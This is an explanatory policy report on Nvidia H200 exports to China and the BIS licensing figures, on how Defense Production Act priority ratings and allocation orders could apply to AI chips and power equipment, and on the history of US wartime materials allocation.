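In August, ByteDance and Tencent received 10,000 H200s each because Beijing had begun to license some imports (Moon, 2026, *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*, citing the *Financial Times*). Beijing still kept most of the chips out of the mainland, and they had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage there,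 two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*).

Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China on November 17. Colette Kress, by then interim chief executive, told investors about the halt and said the company's forecast included no more of these sales, which had totaled $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25. Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

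Two events could explain why Nvidia halted H200 sales to China. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before amid allegations about personal relationships, including one with an alleged Chinese spy. Washington had also issued new export rules one day before the halt, as Technopolis News reported in *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Two days after Nvidia's announcement, a report appeared that Kessler had pressed BIS staff to speed up H200 approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarized the original story from The Information, which relied on three people with knowledge of the matter. Two of them said Kessler had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections.

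### Why the counts differ

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published BIS's licensing records on the same day, November 19. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that 3.4 million chips were requested and more than 879,000 were approved. News coverage added several other numbers, and most of the apparent disagreement arises because the figures measure different things.

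| Number of chips | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 3,444,160 | Nvidia and AMD chips that companies applied to sell to China, December 2025 to May 2026 |
| 879,868 | Chips that BIS approved in that period, across 21 applications |
| 272,000 | The part of the approved total meant for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD |
| About 600,000 | H200s in storage in Hong Kong in early November |
| About 10,000 each | H200s that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained by November |

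*Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), a Russian trade report from ServerNews that cited Bloomberg, gave a figure of 272,000. This does not conflict with the committee's total, because it covers only the four approved companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies: 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD.

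Those four account for about 31% of the chips that BIS approved. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, who called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips sent to China had gone to such companies. But the records do not show how many of the approved chips had been sent. The Pentagon added some approved buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

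In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put the American allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, but BIS approved 150,000 for Tencent. The government's records are the better evidence here, although the Tencent figure includes its subsidiaries.

BIS's summary, dated May 11, also leaves out anything the bureau approved over the following six months, and the pressure on staff that The Information described was recent. The true total could be higher than 880,000.

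The stockpile in Hong Kong is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. For 600,000 chips, $2.4 billion is only $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, it would pay for about 96,000. Kessler's testimony means that nearly all the exports happened after mid-July, so earlier quarters can't account for the rest. Either the stockpile is smaller than Reuters' sources believed, or Nvidia had not yet booked most of those chips as sold.

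### Did the supply conditions ever bind?

The best evidence that the supply conditions limited exports is that BIS approved only about 26% of the chips companies requested, and a third of Nvidia's request for Tencent. Nvidia described its licenses as having "limited volumes." The cap could explain some of the shortfall, since US shipments of the two models were probably too small to support 3.4 million exports.

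But BIS had other reasons to cut the requests, including military links and the risk of smuggling, and it may have wanted to keep volumes low for political reasons. Without the US shipment figures that the sellers gave BIS, outsiders can't tell whether the approvals came close to the cap.

But the supply conditions evidently did not stop later exports. Shipments were trivial until Beijing loosened its import block, and then they grew quickly. If 600,000 H200s did reach Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China, Nvidia should have certified that their sale would not delay American orders and shown that at least 1.2 million H200s had gone to users in the United States.

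Nvidia expects its supply bottleneck to last until at least January 2028, so it is unclear how the company can certify that exports to China cause no delay at home. The H200s may have come from existing stock or from production lines that its newest chips no longer needed. Nvidia may have counted long waits as "normal lead times." BIS may also not have looked very closely. Kessler's reported pressure on staff makes that more plausible, but The Information's account is about speed and other departments' objections, not supply certificates.

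Nvidia may have decided against making some additional H200s for China because it could not honestly certify, as the conditions required, that the new production would not affect American supply. BIS would then have had no application to refuse, so the decision would appear only in Nvidia's production plans and not in license records.

Even so, other causes explain the main events. Beijing's restrictions kept the chips out of mainland data centers. Nvidia then ended the shipments itself, and its public explanations did not mention American customers. Harvey Jones, the new chair of its board, instead said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace," according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The company set up a board committee on national security and export controls that day.

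American buyers got little from this. The H200s now in Hong Kong should all have passed through the United States for testing, while Nvidia could not fill its orders. The GAIN AI Act would have given American companies and universities 15 business days to request them. Some might have wanted an older chip immediately and others might have preferred to wait for a newer one, but the BIS rule did not require Nvidia to ask them.

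## How does a Defense Production Act priority rating work, and could it cover AI chips?

Federal agencies can already move some chip orders ahead of others without the GAIN AI Act. Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law, lets them mark an order as rated, and the supplier must then put it ahead of ordinary orders. Agencies placed more than 2.5 million ratings from fiscal 2018 to 2024, according to *Defense Production Act*, a 2025 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. The Defense Department placed 84% of them because it rates all its procurement contracts.

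A priority rating could cover AI chips, and some chip orders have probably carried one already. But ratings support particular defense, energy and emergency programs, not American buyers in general, and they do not bind TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

### What makes an order rated

The Commerce Department runs the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS), the set of rules for rating industrial goods, including chips. A rated order has four elements:

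- a rating, such as DO-A7
- a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count)
- the signature of someone with authority to place rated orders
- a statement that the order is certified for national defense use

The letters DO or DX give the level of priority. A DO order comes before all unrated orders, and a DX order comes before both DO and unrated orders. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the US military, describes DX as the rating for programs of the highest national urgency and says each use needs the defense secretary's explicit approval. The remaining characters identify the program, such as A7 for military electronic and communications equipment. All programs have equal status, so a DO order for a warship does not outrank a DO order for border security.

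Five agencies can rate orders for their approved programs: the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government. Companies and foreign governments can ask for permission to rate an order. In every case, the secretary of defense, energy or homeland security must already have determined in writing that the program promotes the national defense, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024).

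A supplier must generally accept a rated order, and a full order book is no excuse. If it cannot meet the delivery date even after pushing unrated orders back, it must refuse that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) allows a supplier to turn the order down altogether in only a few cases:

- The buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
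- The supplier doesn't sell that item or perform that service.
- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
- The buyer makes the item itself, unless the buyer is the US government.
- Accepting the order would violate another rule or order under the DPA.

The exception for a supplier's own use could matter for AI chips because several hyperscalers design their own accelerators. A cloud company that had kept all of its chips for its own data centers could refuse a rated order for them. If it had sold some to outsiders in the past two years, it would have to accept rated orders up to the number or the share of production it had sold, whichever was greater.

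But the same cloud company sells computing time to the public, and DPAS covers services as well as goods, so an agency could probably place a rated order for time on the accelerators instead of the accelerators themselves. The company would then have to serve that order ahead of its unrated customers, using chips already running. This may be faster than buying accelerators, since it avoids the wait for chips, buildings and power.

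The supplier cannot charge more or impose worse terms for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one. It has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order. In an emergency, the order can require an answer within hours.

### Who waits when 30,000 rated chips arrive in a full quarter

Suppose a seller will finish 100,000 AI chips this quarter and has promised all of them to customers with unrated orders. An American cloud company is due 60,000, a neocloud 25,000 and a Japanese company 15,000. Early in the quarter, the Pentagon places a DO order for 20,000 chips for a military network and a DX order for 10,000 for a missile warning system. Both orders are due by the last day of the quarter.

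The seller can meet both dates by delaying other customers, so it must accept both orders. That leaves 70,000 chips for customers who expected 100,000. The regulation requires the seller to delay unrated orders where necessary but does not specify which ones. The table shows two ways the seller could divide the remaining chips.

| Buyer | Chips due this quarter | If the seller spreads the delay evenly | If the seller protects its largest customer |
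|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, DX order | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Pentagon, DO order | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| American cloud company | 60,000 | 42,000 | 60,000 |
| Neocloud | 25,000 | 17,500 | 10,000 |
| Japanese company | 15,000 | 10,500 | 0 |

The seller could also protect the Japanese company from delay and make the American companies wait, because the ratings determine only who gets the first 30,000 chips.

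Both Pentagon orders arrive in full and on time, so the DX rating makes no difference here. It matters only when the seller can't fill every rated order by its date. Suppose instead that both orders are due in four weeks and only 25,000 chips will be ready by then. The DX order gets its 10,000, the DO order gets 15,000, and its remaining 5,000 arrive late. Customers with unrated orders get nothing for those four weeks, even if their chips were boxed and ready to ship.

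This holds even if the seller accepted the DO order first. The seller would have to tell the DO customer about the delay immediately and give a new date. Between two DO orders, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first, and if the dates are the same, the seller fills the one it received first.

The 30,000 displaced chips carry over to the next quarter. If the seller will again make 100,000 chips and has already promised them all, it owes 130,000. The delay passes from one group of customers to the next until supply grows or somebody cancels an order.

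Ratings could also affect sales to China. If a Pentagon order left the American cloud company 18,000 chips short by the usual industry standard, the GAIN AI Act would have treated those chips as a backlog and barred the seller from exporting comparable chips to China, even if the Pentagon had not intended to stop exports. Under the January 2026 rule, the seller could argue that the rating, not the exports, caused the delay, and might be able to keep shipping.

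### Delay claims and penalties

If the cloud company's contract entitles it to damages for late delivery, it could not collect them for chips displaced by rated orders, because the DPA shields a supplier from liability when filling a rated order makes it miss an unrated one. The cloud company could still claim damages for delays with another cause, such as a memory shortage, but litigation over which chips were late for which reason could take years.

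The customer whose order is pushed back therefore bears the loss. GAO describes the protection as covering companies that comply with a rating. It is less clear whether it also covers a cloud company whose order is delayed and who then fails its own customers, such as an AI lab that had rented the missing capacity.

Willfully violating the Defense Production Act is a crime. *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), from the American contract chipmaker SkyWater Technology, lists a fine of $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The maximum penalty under the Selective Service Act, a separate law that also supports military ratings, is a $50,000 fine and three years in prison.

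The $10,000 fine dates from 1950 and is less than the price of one high-end accelerator. In November 2024, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the government's use of the DPA, proposed raising it to $100,000, still a trivial sum for Nvidia. A court order would worry a chip seller far more, because the government can ask a judge to make a supplier stop all other work until it has filled the rated orders.

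The government does not know how much priority ratings delay other customers' orders. FEMA officials told GAO that agencies can generally track when they place a rating, but not whether the company had to reschedule unrated orders to fill it.

### Passing the rating to suppliers

A company that receives a rated order must place rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs to fill that order. In the regulation's own example, a company with a DO-A3 order for a ship's navigation system must use a DO-A3 rating to buy the semiconductors. Its chip supplier must do the same with its own suppliers, and so on up the supply chain. Orders below $125,000 don't need a rating if the parts will arrive on time without one.

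Ratings sometimes fail to reach lower-tier suppliers even inside the United States. An industry association told GAO that this had happened, in part because vendors did not know they had to pass the ratings on.

The supply chain for accelerators soon extends outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledges that ratings "have no legal authority outside of the United States." TSMC must follow the rules at its factories in Arizona, but it can ignore a rating at its factories in Taiwan, as can SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea.

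The Defense Department has tried to fill this gap with "security of supply" arrangements, which allow it to ask companies in partner countries for priority delivery on its contracts. As of July 2024, it had these arrangements with 16 countries, and Canada had a separate system. South Korea was on the list, so the department could ask SK Hynix or Samsung to fill its memory orders first. Japan and the Netherlands were also on the list. Taiwan was not, though it may have joined since.

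Even with an arrangement, the Pentagon can only ask for help, which the regulation calls "informal assistance." A memory maker that has sold its 2027 output to other customers might agree to a small American order, especially if its own government encouraged it, but agreeing to a large one would mean giving up money and annoying those customers.

How much the foreign gap matters depends on the size of the order and who receives it. Nvidia could fill the 30,000-chip order without TSMC's cooperation by using chips already in production for other customers. If it could not buy parts in time, the *Preferential scheduling* section of the Code of Federal Regulations would require it to use parts from its inventory. But a rated order to a small American chip designer with no reserved capacity in Taiwan might achieve nothing. The designer would have to accept the order, offer the earliest date it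 could meet, and wait in TSMC's queue.

Allies can also get ratings on their orders to American sellers. Except in Canada's case, the allied government must sponsor the request before it goes to the Defense Department.

### Which accelerator orders could get a rating

Priority ratings most clearly cover AI chips in military orders. The Pentagon rates all its procurement contracts as a matter of policy, so any accelerators it buys directly probably carry a DO rating. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency also rates orders routinely, and accounts for all but four of the department's roughly 412,000 ratings from fiscal 2018 to 2024. Its El Capitan supercomputer runs on AMD accelerators, and the order for that machine may well have been rated.

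No public report has identified a rated order for accelerators, however, and GAO counted ratings by agency, not by product. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reported in May that the White House had approved about $9 billion for Nvidia chips, although Congress still had to approve the money. The report does not mention ratings, but any part of the purchase that the Pentagon handles would fall under its policy.

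A priority rating is harder to extend to chips when the Pentagon buys through a cloud company. Suppose it places a rated order with Microsoft for computing services, and Microsoft needs more accelerators to provide them. The regulation lists "computers when not used as production items" among the goods that companies do not normally rate. A chip that a contractor builds into a radar is a production item, but a chip in Microsoft's own data center probably isn't. In that case, Microsoft would have to ask for permission to pass its rating on to Nvidia. Under the rules, Commerce could grant permission if the rated order would otherwise be late.

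A frontier AI lab that wants chips for a commercial model has a much weaker case. As of March 2025, the government's six priority systems had 50 approved programs, and none of those on the DPAS list is for artificial intelligence. The lab would have to fit its order under an existing program, such as military electronics, intelligence and warning systems, or the protection of critical infrastructure, or persuade one of the three secretaries to approve a new one.

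The rules also bar everyone, including approved programs, from using a rating to get more of an item than they need or to get it sooner than they need it. The Pentagon, for example, could not use ratings to stockpile accelerators for possible later use or to keep them from a company it disliked.

These limits depend on how broadly national defense is defined. The statute lets the president decide which orders are "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense." Grabow (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have used an ever-expanding definition to subsidize the industries they favor. That criticism is mainly about the act's spending powers, but ratings depend on the same definition. A president who decided that national defense required American labs to train the most powerful models could probably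 find a way to rate their chip orders, but would still have to do so for particular programs and orders.

### Allocation orders and the civilian market

Title I also contains a stronger power, which comes closer to what supporters of the GAIN AI Act want. The president may allocate materials, services and facilities, which means deciding how much may go where, whether or not anyone has placed a rated order. The Department of Commerce's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) describes three types of allocation order. Each could apply to the seller with 100,000 chips:

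- A set-aside would make the seller hold back some of its capacity, say 15,000 chips, for rated orders that have not arrived yet.
- A directive would make the seller do something or stop doing it. It could, for example, have to move memory from gaming cards to accelerators.
- An allotment would fix the most that could go to a particular use, such as 40,000 chips for commercial cloud services.

Commerce may use these orders only when ratings cannot meet defense needs, or when relying on ratings would severely disrupt normal business for a long time. It must also spread the burden fairly among suppliers. An order addressed only to Nvidia might fail that requirement if AMD sold similar chips and kept all its civilian customers. Commerce must first write a plan that includes the order's effect on the civilian market and how to soften it.

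If the government wants to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, it must meet two further conditions, which the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* sets out. The president must find that:

- The material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense.
- The government cannot otherwise meet defense needs for it without dislocating the civilian market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship."

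Under the regulation, the commerce secretary makes these findings in writing and the president approves them. A rule that put all American buyers of accelerators ahead of all foreign ones would almost certainly count as controlling general distribution, so it would need both findings.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes findings about scarcity as a condition for any use of Title I. The statute requires them only for controlling the civilian market. That reading fits the government's behavior much better, since the Pentagon could hardly have made such findings for each of its 2.1 million ratings.

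Accelerators would easily meet the scarcity requirement, and a president could reasonably argue that they are essential to defense. The obstacle is the hardship requirement, which is met only if defense needs would disrupt the civilian market. Defense needs for accelerators are small. Even if all of the reported $9 billion went to Nvidia, it would be about 8% of the company's revenue in its latest quarter. The government could get those chips with ordinary ratings, causing some inconvenient delays. Accelerators are scarce because of commercial demand, which doesn't satisfy the hardship requirement.

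The argument changes if the president counts the leading AI labs' own needs as defense needs. Those needs are so large that meeting them through priority ratings would leave many other companies without chips. The legality of an "Americans first" allocation order for AI chips may therefore depend less on the state of the chip market than on whether a court would accept a commercial lab's data center as a matter of national defense. Courts tend to defer to presidents on such questions, but no president has tested this claim.

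There is little precedent for such an order. GAO found only one allocation order from fiscal 2018 to 2024, for medical supplies during the pandemic. FEMA officials told GAO that this order was the first for finished products and that the government had historically used allocation orders for raw materials.

### Ratings for power equipment

The DPA has a separate rule for energy, which may matter more to AI companies than any rating on chips. The president can give priority to orders for materials, equipment and services to maximize domestic energy supplies. The goods or services must be scarce, critical and essential to producing or conserving energy or to building energy facilities, and the government must be unable to get the work done reasonably without the priority.

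A company asks the Energy Department to rate its order, and the department decides whether the project would maximize energy supplies and whether the equipment is critical and essential to it. The Commerce Department then decides whether the equipment is scarce, and can consider delivery times, inventories and how fully factories are running. If it finds that the equipment is scarce, it authorizes the Energy Department to let the company use a rating.

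Accelerators would not qualify, because they consume electricity rather than produce it. But a gas turbine or a transformer for a new power plant might, and a data center could be the plant's main customer. Huang has said that buyers need land, power and a building years in advance, which suggests that priority for power equipment could help some AI companies more than an earlier place in Nvidia's queue. Other utilities and factories waiting for the same equipment would then wait longer.

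Agencies have rarely used ratings this way. From fiscal 2018 to 2024, at most four of the Energy Department's ratings were for work outside its nuclear weapons agency. The department may be preparing to do more. Its internal order *Priorities and Allocations Program* (2026), dated August 5, covers how staff should place rated orders and authorize others to place them.

In 2026, the Trump administration has mostly used the DPA to fund energy projects rather than to issue priority ratings for them. In April, the president declared natural gas pipelines, processing and storage essential to national defense, which allowed the government to fund them under Title III, the part of the act that pays for production. In October, the administration put DPA money into a pipeline to carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy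 projects* (2026). It also announced funding to increase gas and diesel output, but experts doubted it would do much, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026).

Title III could in principle also pay for chip production and, unlike a rating, add to supply. But the Pentagon invested only $388 million in electronics under Title III from fiscal 2018 to 2024, and Nvidia's commitments for memory alone are about 400 times as large.

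### The December 11 deadline

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950. Congress missed the 2025 deadline, and most of the act lapsed from October to November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A short extension then carried it to January 30, 2026. The 2026 defense bill, from which negotiators had dropped the GAIN AI Act, extended it to September 30.

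The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill drafted in August, moved the date to December 11, 2026. It set the same expiration date for a law on sharing information about cyber threats. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported in November that a stopgap was keeping that law in force, so the DPA's extension should be in force too. As of December 5, there was no sign that Congress had extended the DPA further.

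Some priority ratings could continue if the Defense Production Act (DPA) lapsed. The energy power survives the act's expiry unless Congress expressly provides otherwise, and so does the protection from damages for companies that comply with ratings. The Pentagon could also still rely on the Selective Service Act for military orders. A lapse would do more harm to ratings for disaster relief and critical infrastructure, and it would remove the power to issue allocation orders outside energy. Any plan to give American AI companies priority through the DPA would depend on the parts that expire.

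The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, which the House Financial Services Committee approved 41 to 0 in April, would allow the president to use Title I only to deal with a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. It would also extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031. As of August, nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

In practice, this restriction would mostly force the White House to make its reasons for rating orders public. It is a major restriction on paper, because the Pentagon now routinely rates its contracts in peacetime and under the bill would need an emergency or another law to justify this. But the president declares national emergencies, and several dozen are usually in force at once, some of them decades old. A president who wanted to rate orders for AI chips could probably satisfy the bill by declaring an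 emergency over competition with China.

The bill would also set up a subcommittee to study how emerging technologies affect national defense, and the subcommittee could choose to cover AI and semiconductors. It would require a dashboard of all actions that agencies take under the act, which would be more useful for finding out whether the government has rated accelerator orders.

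## How did governments allocate scarce materials in wartime?

The Defense Production Act's powers to rate orders and allocate materials originated in the American mobilization for the Second World War. The government tried three methods between 1940 and 1943. It began with priority ratings, which broke down because officials gave too many orders the highest ratings. Next, it asked thousands of manufacturers to report what they needed, but it could not make good use of the answers. Finally, it divided the supply of steel, copper and aluminum among a few agencies and let each agency divide its own share.

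Munitions output was already near its peak when the last method, the Controlled Materials Plan, took full effect. The monthly figures therefore don't support the view of most historians that the plan solved the problem of war production. It is still the best-documented American attempt to ration industrial goods by quantity, and some of its difficulties would recur with AI chips.

### Why the top rating stopped meaning anything

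A 1940 law let the U.S. government put Army and Navy orders ahead of private and export orders, according to *Rounding Out Defense Organization*, a chapter of an official history of the war administration. On May 31, 1941, a new law extended this power to orders from countries whose defense the president considered vital to the United States, and to the suppliers of companies with priority-rated orders. It also let the president allocate scarce materials directly, so officials could decide, for example, whether aluminum should go into jukeboxes or cooking pots.

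*The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes the first priority ratings, which used three letters, A, B and C, each divided into ten grades. A supplier had to finish A-1 orders before A-2 orders. But an official who rated a contract A-2 risked blame if it was late, so officials tended to rate everything A-1. Contractors, who could rate the orders they placed with their own suppliers, did the same. An A-1 rating soon became only a "hunting license" for materials, with no guarantee of getting them.

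In November 1941, officials split the A-1 priority rating into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j. Time's *Last Chance for Purp* (1942) reported that by August 1942 the Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission, which built merchant ships, were giving "emergency" orders new ratings above even A-1-a. A new top grade helps only while few orders carry it, and officials had the same reasons to overuse each one.

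Ratings could change which orders were filled first, but the underlying problem was that the government had ordered far too much. In January 1942, the new War Production Board (WPB), which ran industrial mobilization, added up the year's military and other war programs. They came to about $60 billion, but the board thought the economy could produce only about $40 billion, according to *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the official history. That June, the available supply of steel was 5.69 million tons and total demand was 11.075 million.

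### A rating compared with an allotment

Suppose a steel mill can roll 100 tons this month. A Navy shipyard orders 80 tons, then an Army tank plant orders 70 and an Army truck plant orders 50. All three orders are rated A-1, so the mill has promised 200 tons.

Because the ratings are equal, the mill fills the orders in the sequence it received them. If the Army then gets a higher rating for tanks, the tank plant's order moves to the front. Alternatively, a central board could divide the 100 tons before anyone places an order, giving 45 to the Navy and 55 to the Army. The Army would then split its 55 between the two plants.

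| Buyer | Tons ordered | Tons received if all are A-1 | Tons received if tanks get a higher rating | Tons received under allotments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy shipyard | 80 | 80 | 30 | 45 |
| Army tank plant | 70 | 20 | 70 | 35 |
| Army truck plant | 50 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The mill ships 100 tons in every case. Under ratings, though, each buyer has a claim to its full order but can't know how much steel will arrive. The truck plant may hire workers and buy tires for trucks it can't build. The Navy will also want the higher rating for its ships, and if it gets it, the tank plant loses its advantage.

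When a government allots steel, every buyer gets less than it ordered but knows the amount in advance, so it can also cancel orders for parts it will no longer need, such as tires. If the Army decides that trucks matter more than tanks, it can move 10 tons of steel from a tank plant to a truck plant without asking the allocation board or taking any steel from the Navy.

According to the official history, a manufacturer with more top-rated orders for parts than it could fill had to fill them in the order it received them. The Navy might therefore get electrical equipment for ships that would not be launched for another year, while the Army waited for parts it needed urgently. Today's rules rank DO orders by delivery date first, which helps only if buyers are honest about when they need the goods.

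### The Production Requirements Plan

The WPB's first replacement for the ratings was the Production Requirements Plan. Each manufacturer reported its contracts, their ratings and its raw material inventories. The board then told the manufacturer how much of each material it could buy and which ratings it could use. Contractors could no longer rate raw material orders themselves, and the board could, in principle, use the reports to add up national supply and demand.

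The plan began as a voluntary trial in late 1941, and about 7,000 manufacturers were taking part when the WPB decided to expand it, according to Time. The board's chairman, Donald Nelson, made it compulsory in the summer of 1942. Time reported that 25,000 contractors had to file, but according to the official history, the plan became mandatory for about 10,000 larger contractors, starting in October.

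Manufacturers complained during the trial, asking "Do you want arms or reports?" Their reports were also unreliable. Contractors had to forecast their needs about five months ahead, and they asked for too much because they expected to receive less than they requested. If challenged later, they could say they had expected a contract that fell through.

According to Time, the officials who met each week to divide materials did not know how much was available. They also did not know how much their own suppliers really needed or what happened to the materials once they reached a factory. Landon-Lane and Rockoff, drawing on David Novick, Melvin Anshen and W. C. Truppner's *Wartime Production Controls* (1949), blame the plan's problems on too small a staff, too little time to prepare, and opposition inside the War Production Board. The armed services also objected because the plan let civilians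 decide what military contractors could buy.

The reports revealed large excess inventories, which helped production in many places, according to the official history. Reviewers at the War Production Board (WPB) found that some shipyards had steel they could not use for 18 months, while the country urgently needed escort vessels to fight submarines. Contractors and supply officers had been hoarding, and the apparent shortage was larger than the real one.

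### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had been at the Army-Navy Munitions Board, joined the WPB in September 1942 and began work on a new system. The armed services wanted a fixed share of each metal to hand out with their contracts, while a WPB committee just back from England recommended the British system for steel. Eberstadt brought the competing groups and British advisers together behind locked doors and announced a compromise on November 2.

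The new plan worked in six steps:

1. Subcontractors told their customers how much metal they needed to make one unit of each product. Prime contractors, which dealt directly with the government, combined these lists with their own and sent the totals to the agency that was buying the goods.
2. These "claimant agencies" gave the WPB an estimate of their total needs. At first there were seven of them, including the War and Navy Departments and an office for civilian supply. By August 1943 there were 14, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943).
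3. The WPB's Requirements Committee compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment of each metal for the quarter.
4. Each agency cut its programs to fit and divided its allotment among its prime contractors.
5. The prime contractors kept what they needed to buy for themselves and passed the rest down to their suppliers. An allotment number went with each order and served as a ration ticket.
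6. Mills filled orders that carried these numbers and reported their shipments to the WPB.

Some manufacturers sold standard products to many customers, so the WPB gave them allotments directly. Anyone who cheated faced up to a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both, which is still the maximum penalty under the Defense Production Act.

Once the committee had divided the metal, the old ratings no longer affected its delivery, so an official could not get more steel by giving an order a higher rating. Novick, Anshen and Truppner considered this the revolutionary step and wrote that "all approved programs had equal validity," according to Alan Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*.

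Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue convincingly that the plan was a retreat from central planning, though historians often describe it as the height of American central planning. Its predecessor covered many more materials, and officials had tried to decide how much each factory could buy. Under the new plan, the WPB controlled only three metals and made only the broadest allocations, leaving agencies and contractors to settle the details. The official history compares the three metals to a rudder because the WPB expected to steer the rest of the economy by allocating them.

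Even this simpler system took eight months to set up. It went into partial operation on April 1, 1943, and full operation on July 1. Eberstadt's files on the plan deal almost entirely with finding staff, since few people with experience in controlling materials would move to Washington. Nelson had heard that President Roosevelt was about to replace him, and in February he fired Eberstadt as a possible rival.

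### What the 1943 figures show

Landon-Lane and Rockoff reproduce the WPB's figures for the fourth quarter of 1943, the plan's second full quarter:

| | Carbon steel (million short tons) | Copper (million pounds) | Aluminum (million pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What agencies requested | 19.6 | 450.4 | 803.4 |
| Estimated supply | 15.4 | 345.0 | 782.5 |
| What the WPB allotted to agencies | 16.7 | 363.8 | 728.0 |
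| What agencies passed on to prime contractors | 15.9 | 331.0 | 685.7 |

Agencies asked for about 27% more carbon steel than the country could supply. They had a reason to exaggerate their needs because they knew the War Production Board would cut their requests.

The War Production Board (WPB) allotted about 9% more carbon steel than it expected the mills to produce, apparently to push them to produce as much as possible. The excess did little harm because agencies did not pass on everything they received. They left about 6% of their aluminum allotment unissued, for example, even though the WPB had allotted less aluminum than was available.

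WPB officials called this "allotment attrition" and were surprised by it. An official Army history gives several explanations, including exaggerated requests, programs that agencies cut after receiving their allotments, and emergency reserves. Landon-Lane and Rockoff infer that by late 1943 the ration tickets were not worth much and supply and demand were nearly in balance. The inference is not conclusive, because an agency that held back tickets as a reserve still expected shortages. But output figures also support it. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminum in October and steel in March 1944, and all three then fell because the government was ordering less.

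### Did the plan increase war production?

The case for the plan comes largely from the journalist Eliot Janeway, who wrote in 1951 that it "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower." American munitions output rose from about $32 billion in 1942 to $56 billion in 1943, in constant prices. Many later historians repeated Janeway's claim, and Rockoff had accepted it too in a 1984 book.

Annual figures can't show how the US Controlled Materials Plan affected war output because the plan began in the middle of 1943, so Landon-Lane and Rockoff used monthly ones. Munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime maximum when the plan became compulsory in July. The economist Simon Kuznets's quarterly estimates, which adjust for the inefficiency of new war industries, show net war output rising only 2.3% between the second and fourth quarters of 1943.

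They also tested statistically for changes in the growth of each type of munitions. For most types, growth sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. Ammunition production sped up in February 1943, but the plan had not yet taken effect. In a separate test that accounted for unemployment, the plan's estimated effect was positive for every type except aircraft, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

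Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt that the plan worked before it formally began, even though agencies knew from November 1942 that they would have to cut their programs. The WPB had little credibility by then, and a company that expected rationing in eight months had good reason to hoard steel.

A better defense is that the plan improved efficiency without raising total output much. In the merchant shipyards, steel inventories fell to their lowest level in August 1943, but they had begun falling in May and later recovered. Labor productivity there rose about 12% between the start of the plan and the next productivity peak, but most of that gain probably came from building the same ship designs repeatedly. In aircraft production, the office that allotted aluminum overstated its needs for two quarters, and factories kept building planes faster than its official allotment should have allowed.

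Government money explains the boom more convincingly. Washington paid for new factories and offered contractors good profits at little risk. Alcoa, the dominant aluminum producer, tripled its output between 1941 and 1943 after the government offered to finance new plants. Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the mobilization to a gold rush. Gropman's separate essay *Industrial Mobilization* similarly credits generous federal funding for construction, along with the conversion of civilian factories.

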